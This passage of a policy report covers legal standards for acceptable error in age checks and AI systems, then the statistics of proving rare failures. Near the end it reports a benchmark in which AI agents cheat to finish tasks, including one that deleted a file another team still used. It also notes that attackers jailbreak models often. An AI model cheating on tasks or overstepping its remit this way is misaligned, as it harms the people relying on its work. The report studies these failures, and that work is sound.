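A method must also detect at least 98% of attempts to circumvent it. KGI objects that the score depends on which techniques the tester uses. A system that catches every printed photograph but misses every AI-generated video would score 98% if the tester made 980 attempts with photographs and 20 with video, but 50% if the tester made 500 of each. The objection is convincing because children will quickly share whichever trick works.

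New York requires an accredited third party to test and certify each age-check method every year. Inside Privacy's *New York publishes final SAFE for Kids Act rules* lists what the tests cover, including false acceptance, false rejection, inconclusive results, circumvention and the deletion of users' data. Platforms must keep the results for at least ten years, according to ZwillGen's *New York’s Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026). They do not have to publish the results, so parents and outside researchers may never find out how well a platform's checks perform.

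The rules let platforms choose among age estimation, verification and inference. Ofcom is wary of inference because it doubts that the models work, whereas New York will allow any model that passes the tests. Platforms must offer at least one method and one route of appeal that do not require government ID.

An error also does less harm to the user in New York than it would under the British ban. ZwillGen points out that a platform may not shut out a minor who lacks parental consent. It has to offer the service without the addictive feed, so an adult mistaken for a child can still read posts from the accounts they follow. A British 16-year-old who fails every check would lose access to the whole platform. A 17-year-old who passes as an adult in New York sees a personalised feed rather than a pornography site, so a limit of 15% may be reasonable for feeds even if it is too high for pornography.

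The rules may still face a challenge in court. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, calls laws of this kind "categorically unconstitutional" in *New York’s Final SAFE for Kids Rules Cement an Unconstitutional Censorship Regime*. It objects to the restriction on feeds itself, so more accurate age checks would not resolve its objection.

### The European Union and other American rules

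Article 28 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms that minors can use to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures for their privacy, safety and security. Under its guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission assesses age checks on accuracy, reliability, robustness, intrusiveness and discrimination, again without percentages. The method depends on the risk, so the Commission expects verification for pornography and gambling, while estimation can be enough for lower-risk services. A pornography site that relied on face estimation could therefore satisfy Ofcom and still fall short of what the Commission normally expects. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission uses them to judge whether a platform has complied with Article 28.

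Some American laws do not require an age check. The federal children's privacy law, COPPA, applies to services aimed at children under 13, and to other services only if they have "actual knowledge" that a user is under 13. A general website that never asks about age will rarely have this knowledge, so a company can benefit from not finding out. If it installs a model that estimates users' ages, it may learn that some are under 13 and take on new duties as a result.

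Other states require "reasonable" verification. A Texas law on pornography, which the US Supreme Court upheld in June 2025, allows a site to check government ID or to use a commercially reasonable method based on records such as mortgages or employment. The law sets no error rate. As passed in 2024, California's SB 976, a law on addictive feeds, applied at first only where a platform had actual knowledge that a user was a minor. From January 2027, the platform must have "reasonably determined" that the user is not a minor.

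States can also set requirements for a single company through a settlement. In 2026 Meta reached a settlement with a group of states. KGI reports that it contains detailed requirements for how Meta must determine which users receive the court-ordered protections. A settlement can be more specific than a statute because the states negotiate it with a company whose systems they have investigated. But Meta's settlement does not bind competitors, even those that use an identical age check.

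| Regime | Standard | Limit on false acceptance | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, pornography | "Highly effective" | No figure | The company's records of testing against four criteria |
| Australia, under-16s' accounts | "Reasonable steps" | No figure | The steps the platform took, and its reasons |
| New York, addictive feeds | Accuracy minimums | 0.1% to 15%, depending on age | Yearly certification by an accredited third party |
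| EU, platforms that minors can use | "Appropriate and proportionate" | No figure | An assessment of the method against the risk |
| Texas, pornography | "Reasonable" verification | No figure | Use of a permitted type of method |
| COPPA, children's data | "Actual knowledge", for general services | No figure | What the company knew |

### The dispute over numbers

Companies that sell age checks asked Ofcom for a numerical accuracy threshold in its consultations of 2023 and 2024. Ofcom replied that numerical thresholds "may play a role" over time alongside its criteria, according to Biometric Update's *Start assessments now and consider age assurance robustness*. The final guidance did not include one, and the industry's trade body, the AVPA, worried that this would lead to legal disputes, as Biometric Update's *Ofcom publishes highly anticipated age assurance statement* reports. The government's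 request for an assessment at age 16 gave Ofcom another chance to set a baseline, but the main result was a list of methods.

The vendors have a commercial interest in numerical limits, since a product certified to meet a legal limit is easier to sell, but they also have a good argument. Under a phrase like "highly effective", a company may learn whether its check was good enough only when Ofcom decides to fine it, as AVS Group did. A company in New York can test its software against the limits before launch. A numerical limit also lets a developer with an unfamiliar method prove that it works without waiting for the regulator to add it to a list.

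Ofcom describes its guidance as flexible and technology-neutral. The chief advantage is that the standard can rise. Ofcom expects companies to review periodically whether new technology would make their checks more accurate, whereas a New York platform whose check accepts 14% of 17-year-olds has no legal reason to improve it. Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, also told the BBC that countries with strict rules for pornography sites had found that the rules did not work, as Stanciuc reports. That is an argument against prescribing a method, but a regulator can limit errors and still let companies choose their method.

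Another reason for caution in 2024 was that Ofcom saw limited independent evidence that age checks could tell children of different ages apart to a highly effective standard. The AVPA called this a "strawman argument", according to Biometric Update's *Highly effective age assurance poorly defined in Ofcom consult says AVPA*. Ofcom has since accepted that four methods can work at 16. This only partly vindicates the AVPA, because three of the four rely on records or documents, and the fourth needs a second check for people near the age limit. But NIST's tests and Ofcom's power to demand data from companies now make the lack of evidence a weaker reason for not publishing a figure.

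Ofcom could keep its four criteria and publish figures as a benchmark, as HSE does with its bands of tolerable risk. A company whose check met the benchmark would have a rough idea of whether it complied, and Ofcom could tighten the figures as the software improved. Publishing such figures is politically difficult, but New York's attorney general has published a limit that allows about one in seven 17-year-olds to pass as adults.

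The Georgetown researchers at KGI accept numerical limits but think New York set too few. Its rules set five limits on false acceptance but only require testers to measure false rejection, so a check that classed every user as a minor would meet every limit. KGI argues that this encourages platforms to choose methods that turn adults away. Platforms have a commercial reason to let adults in, because personalised feeds keep people on the service. That reason is weaker for small groups, such as adults with no documents, because a platform loses little revenue by excluding them. KGI therefore wants limits on both errors and a requirement that platforms offer more than one method.

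It also recommends that regulators test the whole system. New York certifies each method separately, so its limits do not cap the combined errors of a platform that offers several. If users could try three methods that each wrongly accepted 15% of 17-year-olds, and the errors were independent, the three together would accept 39%. Among children aged 8 to 13, three methods at the 1% limit would together accept 3%. Ofcom's guidance is ahead of New York's rules in this respect because Ofcom already judges the process as a whole, but it sets no numerical limit on errors.

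KGI wants limits on the other errors, but for circumvention it would replace New York's 98% with a qualitative duty to deal with the most common tricks. These positions are consistent, because a tester can measure how many 15-year-olds pass a check by recruiting a representative sample of them, but can't draw a representative sample of the tricks that children will use next year. A platform's response to new tricks is therefore better evidence than its score on old ones.

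## What AI laws require of a system's behaviour

New York's limits on false acceptance apply to one narrow task. General AI laws cover software ranging from programs that rank job applicants to chatbots that write code, and none sets a maximum failure rate. The broadest, the EU's AI Act, bans a few practices and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include systems used in hiring, education, credit and policing, as well as AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT.

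*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and moved several of its deadlines.

| Part of the Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Original bans in Article 5 | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| New bans on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring and policing | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
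| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |

The EU postponed the high-risk duties mainly because the technical standards that explain how to meet them were late. According to the law firm Cooley's guide, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, companies would otherwise have had to demonstrate compliance without finalised benchmarks. A high-risk system already on sale when the duties start is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A product whose developer keeps updating it may soon lose the exemption.

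### Bans that depend on safeguards

Some of the bans in Article 5 cover practices a company can choose to avoid, such as collecting facial images indiscriminately from the internet to build a recognition database. Other bans depend partly on how a system affects people. One covers AI that uses deceptive techniques and distorts someone's behaviour in a way reasonably likely to cause significant harm, whether or not the company intended the harm. A chatbot developer cannot be sure that this will never happen. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's guidelines expect developers to build in safeguards against prohibited uses, but only those that are "appropriate", "feasible" and "proportionate". In practice, then, even some of the outright bans require reasonable effort of developers.

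The two new bans make the role of safeguards explicit. They cover AI that generates realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without their consent, and AI that generates child sexual abuse material. A developer breaks them by selling a system intended for either purpose. The developer of an ordinary image generator can also break them, but only if such images are both a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and available to users without significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to "reliably prevent" them and to correct misuse. A user breaks the bans only by using a system for the purpose of making such material.

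One harmful image therefore does not prove that the developer broke the law. If a generator's filters stop 99.7% of 100,000 monthly attempts to undress someone in a photograph, it still produces 300 images a month. The regulation sets no failure rate above which prevention stops being reliable. Its recitals, the introductory notes that guide interpretation, are slightly more lenient than the ban itself. They treat safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images. Copying competitors' safeguards is not enough, because the developer must also be able to demonstrate that its own safeguards work.

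Safeguards against generating child sexual abuse material are awkward to test, because a tester who gets past them produces the material. The recitals accept red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to test it) where national law provides a defence for it, so a developer may be able to gather better evidence in some EU countries than in others.

### Residual risk "judged to be acceptable"

For high-risk systems, the central provision is Article 9, on risk management. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 9*, the provider, which is usually the company that developed the system, must:

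- identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights;
- estimate those risks, both in intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse;
- take account of further risks that appear once the system is in use;
- adopt measures to deal with them.

The provider must repeat these steps throughout the system's life. The measures must ensure that the residual risk, both from each hazard and overall, "is judged to be acceptable".

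Article 9 does not specify who judges. For most of the listed uses, including hiring and credit, the provider judges first because it assesses its own compliance before selling the system. Levy and Perl cite the legal scholar Ebers's objection that providers largely certify themselves without independent technical scrutiny. An authority can challenge the provider's judgement later, but the Act sets no figure for it to compare with the provider's.

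Article 9 requires the provider to test the system before it goes on sale, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. Because the thresholds are probabilistic, a system can meet them and still sometimes fail. Suppose the provider of a program that screens CVs decides in advance that it may wrongly reject at most 5% of qualified applicants. If the program rejects 62 of 1,000 qualified applicants in the test, or 6.2%, it fails, and the provider cannot rescue it by raising the threshold to 7%. But the provider could have chosen 10% at the outset, and an authority that objected would have to argue that 10% was not "appropriate" for a hiring program. The rule stops providers from changing the threshold after seeing the results, but does much less to stop them from setting a lax one.

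Article 9 also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Read literally, it excludes all other risks, however serious.

How much a provider must spend on reducing risk is unclear. The 2021 draft required providers to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible" through design, and the final text requires it "in as far as technically feasible". Legal scholars disagree about whether this lets a provider weigh the cost of a precaution against its benefit. If it does not, a provider would have to take any technically feasible precaution, whatever it costs. That would be stricter than the British test of gross disproportion, which can require a precaution that costs several times its benefit but still sets a limit.

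Those who favour weighing costs point out that the Act also aims to support innovation and that "acceptable" is a broad word. The opposing argument is that the European Parliament proposed an explicit reasonableness test for this part of Article 9, and the final text left it out. Neither argument settles the matter. Until a standard, guideline or court settles it, a cautious provider should at least record which precautions it rejected and why.

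### An "appropriate" level of accuracy

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. It sets no minimum level, but it requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Providers must declare the system's level of accuracy, and the metric they used, in its instructions for use.

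Buyers can use the declaration to compare systems, such as two diagnostic programs a hospital is considering, and regulators can test whether the declared accuracy is true. As with age checks, though, a single accuracy figure can hide a very high rate of one kind of error.

*Article 15*, a guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, turns the duty into a yes-or-no checklist. One item is whether the system's accuracy, error rates and limits are documented. A provider could answer yes for a system that is wrong half the time. The checklist is a sensible way to make sure the evidence exists, but somebody still has to decide whether that accuracy is appropriate.

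Article 15's wording is stricter for faults and attacks. A system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and inconsistencies, and simply "resilient" to outsiders' attempts to manipulate it. But the article also requires technical solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", so the duty to resist attacks is again a matter of degree. If any successful attack counted as a breach, few language models could comply, since Bengio and colleagues found that attackers with ten tries succeeded about half the time.

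### Data "free of errors"

The first draft of the Act came closer to demanding certainty. The Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021) set out the Commission's proposal for member states to comment on. Article 10 of the proposal required providers to train and test high-risk systems on data that was "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete".

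Hardly any large dataset could meet that description. Suppose a provider uses a million chest scans, labelled by radiologists, to train a program to read such scans. If 1% of the labels are wrong, the dataset contains 10,000 errors. The provider could pay other radiologists to check the labels, but radiologists sometimes disagree about what a scan shows, and there may be no better ground truth to settle it. Completeness is no easier to prove, because a dataset could always include more patients.

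The final Article 10 requires data that are "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the intended purpose. The qualifier replaces an impossible result with a duty of effort, though a demanding one. Read literally, it would require providers to keep correcting labels long after the corrections had stopped improving the system. The European Commission's *Article 10* prints the provision beneath a short summary that omits the qualifier and describes the data as "free of errors". The summary is not binding, but a small company that read only the summary would think the law required an impossible result.

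Even perfect data would not have made the system's behaviour certain, because a model can make errors on new scans however carefully its developer labelled the old ones. The draft would therefore have imposed an absolute duty on data quality and still left a residual risk in the system.

The 2026 amendments softened another duty in much the same way. Companies previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Now they must take measures to support AI literacy, and Article 4 adds that they need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

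### California's "not foreseeably capable"

California nearly adopted an absolute rule about how chatbots behave. Assembly Bill 1064 would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of conduct such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexual exchanges, according to Tech Policy Press' *Newsom Sides With Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*. The findings in the California Legislature's *CA AB 1064 September 2025 (Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act)* (2025) call children's use of inadequately protected chatbots "a reckless social experiment".

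An earlier version of AB 1064 was broader. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* lists chatbots that could foreseeably try to give a child mental health therapy or cause a harmful emotional attachment. The Senate then narrowed the bill to companion chatbots and "the most egregiously harmful behaviors", according to the California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

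A shorter list of harms did not make the test much easier to pass, because "capable" covers anything a chatbot could do, however rarely. If a chatbot encourages self-harm once in every million messages, and a million children each send it 20 messages a day, it will encourage self-harm about 20 times a day. A developer that had measured the rate would foresee this. A court might have read "foreseeably" more generously, as covering only harms that are likely in ordinary use, but the bill specified no rate. Under the strict reading, a company that tested thoroughly might even have been worse off, since it could hardly call a failure unforeseeable after finding it.

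The trade association CCIA (2025) and its allies asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill, citing vague definitions and "unreasonable knowledge standards". According to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025), other critics argued that it would have required chatbots to give factually accurate responses, leaving companies and regulators to decide what is factual. Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. He supported its intent but feared that it could lead to "a total ban on the use of these products by minors". His concern was reasonable, because excluding children would have been the safest way to comply. Excluding them would also have required an age check, which makes errors too.

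The EU's new bans on intimate images also rely on foreseeability, but they let a developer defend itself by showing it had reasonable and adequate safeguards. AB 1064 could have included a similar defence and kept its list of harms. Its supporters might have answered that a duty to have adequate safeguards is much easier for a company to argue about. That is true, and laws that allow some failures usually have this drawback.

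Hours before the veto, Newsday reports, Newsom signed SB 243, a law about procedures that requires companies to remind users that they are talking to a chatbot, with a notice every three hours for minors. Companies must also maintain a protocol to prevent self-harm content and to refer suicidal users to crisis services. A company can prove that it has a protocol far more easily than it can prove that its chatbot is incapable of harm, but having a protocol is little evidence of how often the chatbot still causes harm. SB 243's special duties towards minors also depend on what the company knows about a user's age, so they may not cover a child whom the company takes for an adult. In his veto message, Axios reports, Newsom promised to develop a further bill on children's AI safety in 2026, building on the framework in SB 243.

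### An "insignificant" likelihood of revealing personal data

A language model can memorise and repeat parts of its training data, including names and phone numbers. If someone can recover personal data from a model, the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, may apply to the model itself. In *Opinion 28/2024* (2024), the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, set a very strict but not absolute standard for when a model is anonymous and falls outside that law.

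The likelihood that somebody could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood that a user could obtain such data by querying the model, intentionally or not. In both cases, the developer must consider all the means that it or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

The Board did not attach a percentage to "insignificant" or make clear how the number of queries should count. Even if the chance per query were one in a billion, a service that answers two billion queries a day would reveal someone's data about twice a day. Regulators are to decide case by case, using evidence such as how the developer selected and cleaned the data and how well the model withstood known extraction attacks. The burden of proof is on the developer. If its documents do not show that it took effective measures, the regulator can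 conclude that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

A finding that a model is anonymous may also not last, because a better extraction attack could later reveal personal data in the unchanged model.

### Acceptable risk under the EU's code of practice

The AI Act has additional rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Their developers must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are large-scale harms such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* gives the details in its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025).

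The code has each developer define acceptable risk for itself. Signatories commit to "specifying systemic risk acceptance criteria", in the wording reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, and to using them when they decide whether to develop, release or use a model. The procedure works roughly as follows:

1. For each risk, the developer defines measurable tiers, mainly according to what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached.
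2. It explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and justifies that choice.
3. It tests the model and estimates how far its safeguards reduce the risk.
4. It adds a safety margin, because tests can miss abilities and attackers can get around safeguards.
5. It goes ahead only if it finds each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable.

The law firm Gilbert + Tobin notes that the full assessment comes immediately before release, with lighter evaluations at other points in the model's life.

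An example with invented figures shows how much depends on the developer's choices. Suppose a developer places a model in its dangerous tier for hacking if it completes at least 25 of 50 test attacks. Because testers may not have drawn out the model's full ability, the developer subtracts a margin of 10 and treats any score of 15 or more as dangerous. A model that scores 18 would then need stronger safeguards before release. With a margin of 5, the cut-off would be 20 and the same model could be released without them. Two developers could therefore follow the code in good faith, get identical test results and make opposite decisions about safeguards.

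METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has published a template for the document in which a developer sets all this out. It contains example language, placeholders and a section on deciding whether risks are acceptable, but the developer still has to choose and defend its own thresholds.

The developer also has to defend its criteria to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. This makes the code considerably stronger than a voluntary promise. A written criterion also commits the developer before it knows the results, much like the thresholds in Article 9. But there is no official level of acceptable risk for the AI Office to enforce, so it would have to show that the developer's reasoning was poor. The recitals to the 2026 amendments also say that codes of practice do not create a presumption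 of conformity, although a developer may rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. Signing the code therefore does not prove that a model is acceptably safe.

### State laws that regulate the process

American states have focused on what developers document and report. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer sets thresholds for catastrophic risk and what it does when a model may reach them. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its assessment of these risks. It generally has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state.

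SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It does not specify how likely such an incident must be before a developer has to hold a model back. By contrast, HSE's criterion for accidents that could kill 50 people limits their likelihood.

A developer can break SB 53 by departing from its own framework, so a company that makes strict promises faces more legal risk than one that makes vague ones. Publishing the frameworks partly corrects this, since journalists, customers and rival companies can see whose promises are vague. They also have more frameworks to compare. At least 12 companies had published one by November 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, more than double the number at the start of that year.

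New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have set a requirement for the model itself, by forbidding developers to release one that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor then negotiated changes that brought the law closer to California's.

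Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits, which start in 2028, can reveal that a company skipped the tests it promised to run, but confirming that a developer followed its framework doesn't show that the framework is strict enough.

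A developer can comply fully with these laws without knowing its model's failure rate. Regulators can therefore enforce them while the science of testing is still immature, but the public gets little assurance about the outcome. A model could cause a catastrophe even if its developer had published every document, met every deadline and passed every audit.

### Bills before the US Congress

Federal legislators have proposed going further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and allow the government to block dangerous ones. They would leave stronger state laws in place.

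The proposals differ in what a developer would have to do before release. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get the government's approval before anyone could use an advanced model, as the maker of a new medical device must. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act includes evaluations and a power to block models but sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could presumably see evidence that a developer would not choose to submit. It would also let the government require limits on how fast models' capabilities grow, and would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

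A requirement for approval would put more of the burden of proof on developers than the state laws do. Weak evidence tends to delay a model's release if the developer must obtain approval, but tends to allow it if the government must find a danger before blocking the model. Either way, the regulator would still need to decide what level of danger is unacceptable, because a power to block "dangerous" models does not set that threshold.

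### Whether the law should set a number

Levy and Perl object that no major AI framework defines acceptable risk in numbers, and their objection applies to nearly every rule described here. They propose a statistical certificate that outsiders could confirm or overturn by repeating the test against the same published limit and over the same range of inputs, which is not possible with a finding that a risk was "judged to be acceptable".

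One reply is that a number chosen now would be arbitrary. HSE could base its bands on long experience of workplace accidents, but there is no comparable record of catastrophes caused by AI. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each strengthened the safeguards on new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help someone make biological weapons. A legal limit of one in a million would have been little use to these companies, since their tests had not produced a probability to compare with it. They sensibly took precautions because they were uncertain, and a numerical limit might not have prompted them to do so.

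Another reply is that companies would game the number, for example by choosing a flattering unit. A chatbot that encourages self-harm once in a million messages could be advertised as 99.9999% safe. A child who sends it 20 messages a day would have about a 0.7% chance of receiving such a message within a year, and a million such children would receive roughly 7,300 of them. A limit would have to specify the unit, the users and the kinds of conversation it covers, or developers would choose whichever version looked best. A developer could also train its model to do well on a fixed test without making it any safer elsewhere.

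The AI Act leaves much of the detail to technical standards. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* also looks to harmonised standards, further guidance and delegated acts (detailed rules that the Commission adopts under a law) to keep the Act's safeguards effective as the technology changes. Relying on standards and guidance avoids writing a figure into a statute that is slow to amend. But the high-risk duties have already been delayed by at least a year because the standards were late, and once published, the standards may describe how to measure accuracy without stating how much is enough.

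The objections to a numerical threshold are convincing for rare catastrophes, whose probability nobody can yet estimate well. They are much weaker for failures that happen often enough to be counted, such as a hiring program rejecting qualified applicants or a filter missing requests for fake nude images. A threshold for these failures is hard to call premature, because Article 9 already requires every provider of a high-risk system to choose one before testing. The provider records its choice in technical documents that an authority can demand but the public normally cannot see. The EU could start by requiring providers to publish their thresholds and results. After a few years, regulators would know what error rates good hiring programs achieve, and could set a limit that was neither arbitrary nor chosen by the company being regulated.

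## What testing and proof can show about rare failures

Once a regulator sets a limit, the developer has to show that its system stays within it. Testing works well for common failures, such as a hiring program that wrongly rejects 5% of qualified applicants. It works much less well for rare ones, because a test that finds no failures may have been too short to catch one. Some researchers therefore want developers to prove mathematically that a system is safe, but a proof covers only what someone has specified exactly.

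### The rule of three

Suppose a chatbot fails with the same probability p in every conversation, and its developer tests n conversations that are independent of each other and representative of real use. The chance that none of them fails is (1 − p)^n, the same formula that gave the odds of a contaminated batch passing the Listeria test. If all n tests are clean, the developer wants to know how high p could still plausibly be. The usual convention is to find the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

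(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three: after n clean tests, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this rate allows in a billion conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
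| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

A developer whose system completes 3 million tests without a failure can claim a failure rate below one in a million. A chatbot with a one-in-a-million rate would still fail 1,000 times in a billion conversations. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the tests can't show that.

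The 95% confidence level is a choice about how convincing the evidence must be, much like a legal standard of proof. At 50% confidence, roughly the balance of probabilities, about 693,000 tests without a failure would support the claim that the failure rate is below one in a million. At 99%, the developer would need 4.6 million. A single failure during testing raises the 95% upper bound on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of tests.

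### Aviation's target and its exception for software

Aviation's target is no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate that if a system just met this target, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of even one such failure over 30 years. They consider the requirement reasonable because each aircraft has many such systems.

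By the rule of three, testing a system against this target would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. NASA engineers Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion in 1993. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, they considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers running a single copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see it fail. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait 114 years.

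Engineers can instead fix each bug they find and extrapolate from the improvement. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after one fix to 0.08% after six. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years. The remaining bugs are hard to find because the bugs that cause frequent failures show up first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

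Aviation regulators therefore do not ask for a measured failure rate for software. Littlewood and Strigini note that the one-in-a-billion requirement excluded software faults. Under the current standard, DO-178C, engineers assign software a level based on how serious a failure would be, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety). The level determines how rigorously they must develop and check the software. Level A has 71 objectives, which include tracing every requirement to the code and testing every condition that can affect a decision, while level D has 26. The standard omits guidance on predicting failure rates from development data because, as quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

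Looking back after nearly two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, still objected that the industry required a very low failure probability and then accepted weaker evidence because nobody could demonstrate it. They preferred to admit that confidence is limited, or to openly set a less demanding target at first. Others had used the same arithmetic to defend the standard, arguing that it was right not to ask for the impossible. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, takes a position between the two. He argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that a company that only follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

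Aviation's safety record supports rigorous development. Levy and Perl, citing a 2011 source, report that no commercial aircraft has crashed because of a failure in software certified under the standard. But software can meet its requirements and still be dangerous. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor, largely as its requirements specified.

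Aviation is therefore a weaker precedent for a numerical limit on AI failure rates than it first appears. A law that required developers to measure an AI system's failure rate and show that it was below one in a billion would be stricter than aviation's rules for software.

### Measured failure rates in late 2026

Chatbot developers can run tests much faster than aircraft engineers can. If a conversation takes a minute and the developer runs 10,000 at a time, 3 million conversations take five hours. Butler and Finelli recognised that testers could measure very low failure rates for a system that rarely receives inputs, if they can test it much faster than real time. But published tests of AI models have so far mostly found failure rates far above one in a million.

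The AI security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. It includes a test of how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, with five runs of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest score, 0.8%, compared with 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

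These differences are large enough to help a company choose a model. But a company that ran 10,000 similar tasks a day with the best model would still have about 80 cases of cheating daily. Even a perfect score would not show that cheating was very rare. Runs of the same scenario probably tend to have similar results, so the test may be closer to 25 independent observations than to hundreds. With 25 observations and no cheating, the upper bound on the cheating rate is about 11%.

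In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how much repetition matters. They wrote 136 groups of four closely related questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They asked each of 18 models every question six times, then used the results to estimate how often a model would answer correctly on a single attempt and how often it would get a whole group right on 16 attempts, four for each question. The last column of the table shows what the 16-attempt figure would be if every attempt had the same chance of failing, independently of the others.

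| Model | One attempt correct | All 16 correct | All 16 correct, if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

A model that looks nearly perfect on single attempts can fail a good deal more often when it has to be right every time. The models still did much better than independent failures would predict, because their errors cluster. GPT-6.2 Astra tended to get the same few questions wrong on every attempt, so asking it a question six times gives little more evidence than asking once. Asking related questions is more informative, because failing one question in a group only weakly predicted failure on the others. A developer applying the rule of three should therefore count different situations, not repeated runs.

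These results do not show how often models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. This makes the test harder for AI than a random sample of easy questions. People answered 91% of the original questions correctly on a single try.

Different models also fail on the same questions. In one group of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. This limits what a developer can gain by having several models check each other's answers. Butler and Finelli examined the same idea for ordinary software. If three programs fail independently, each once in a million runs, two of them will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But when Knight and Leveson tested 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than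 independence predicted. If failures are not independent, the developer has to measure how often the programs fail together, which takes as much testing as measuring the failure rate of a single very reliable program.

### Why clean tests can mislead

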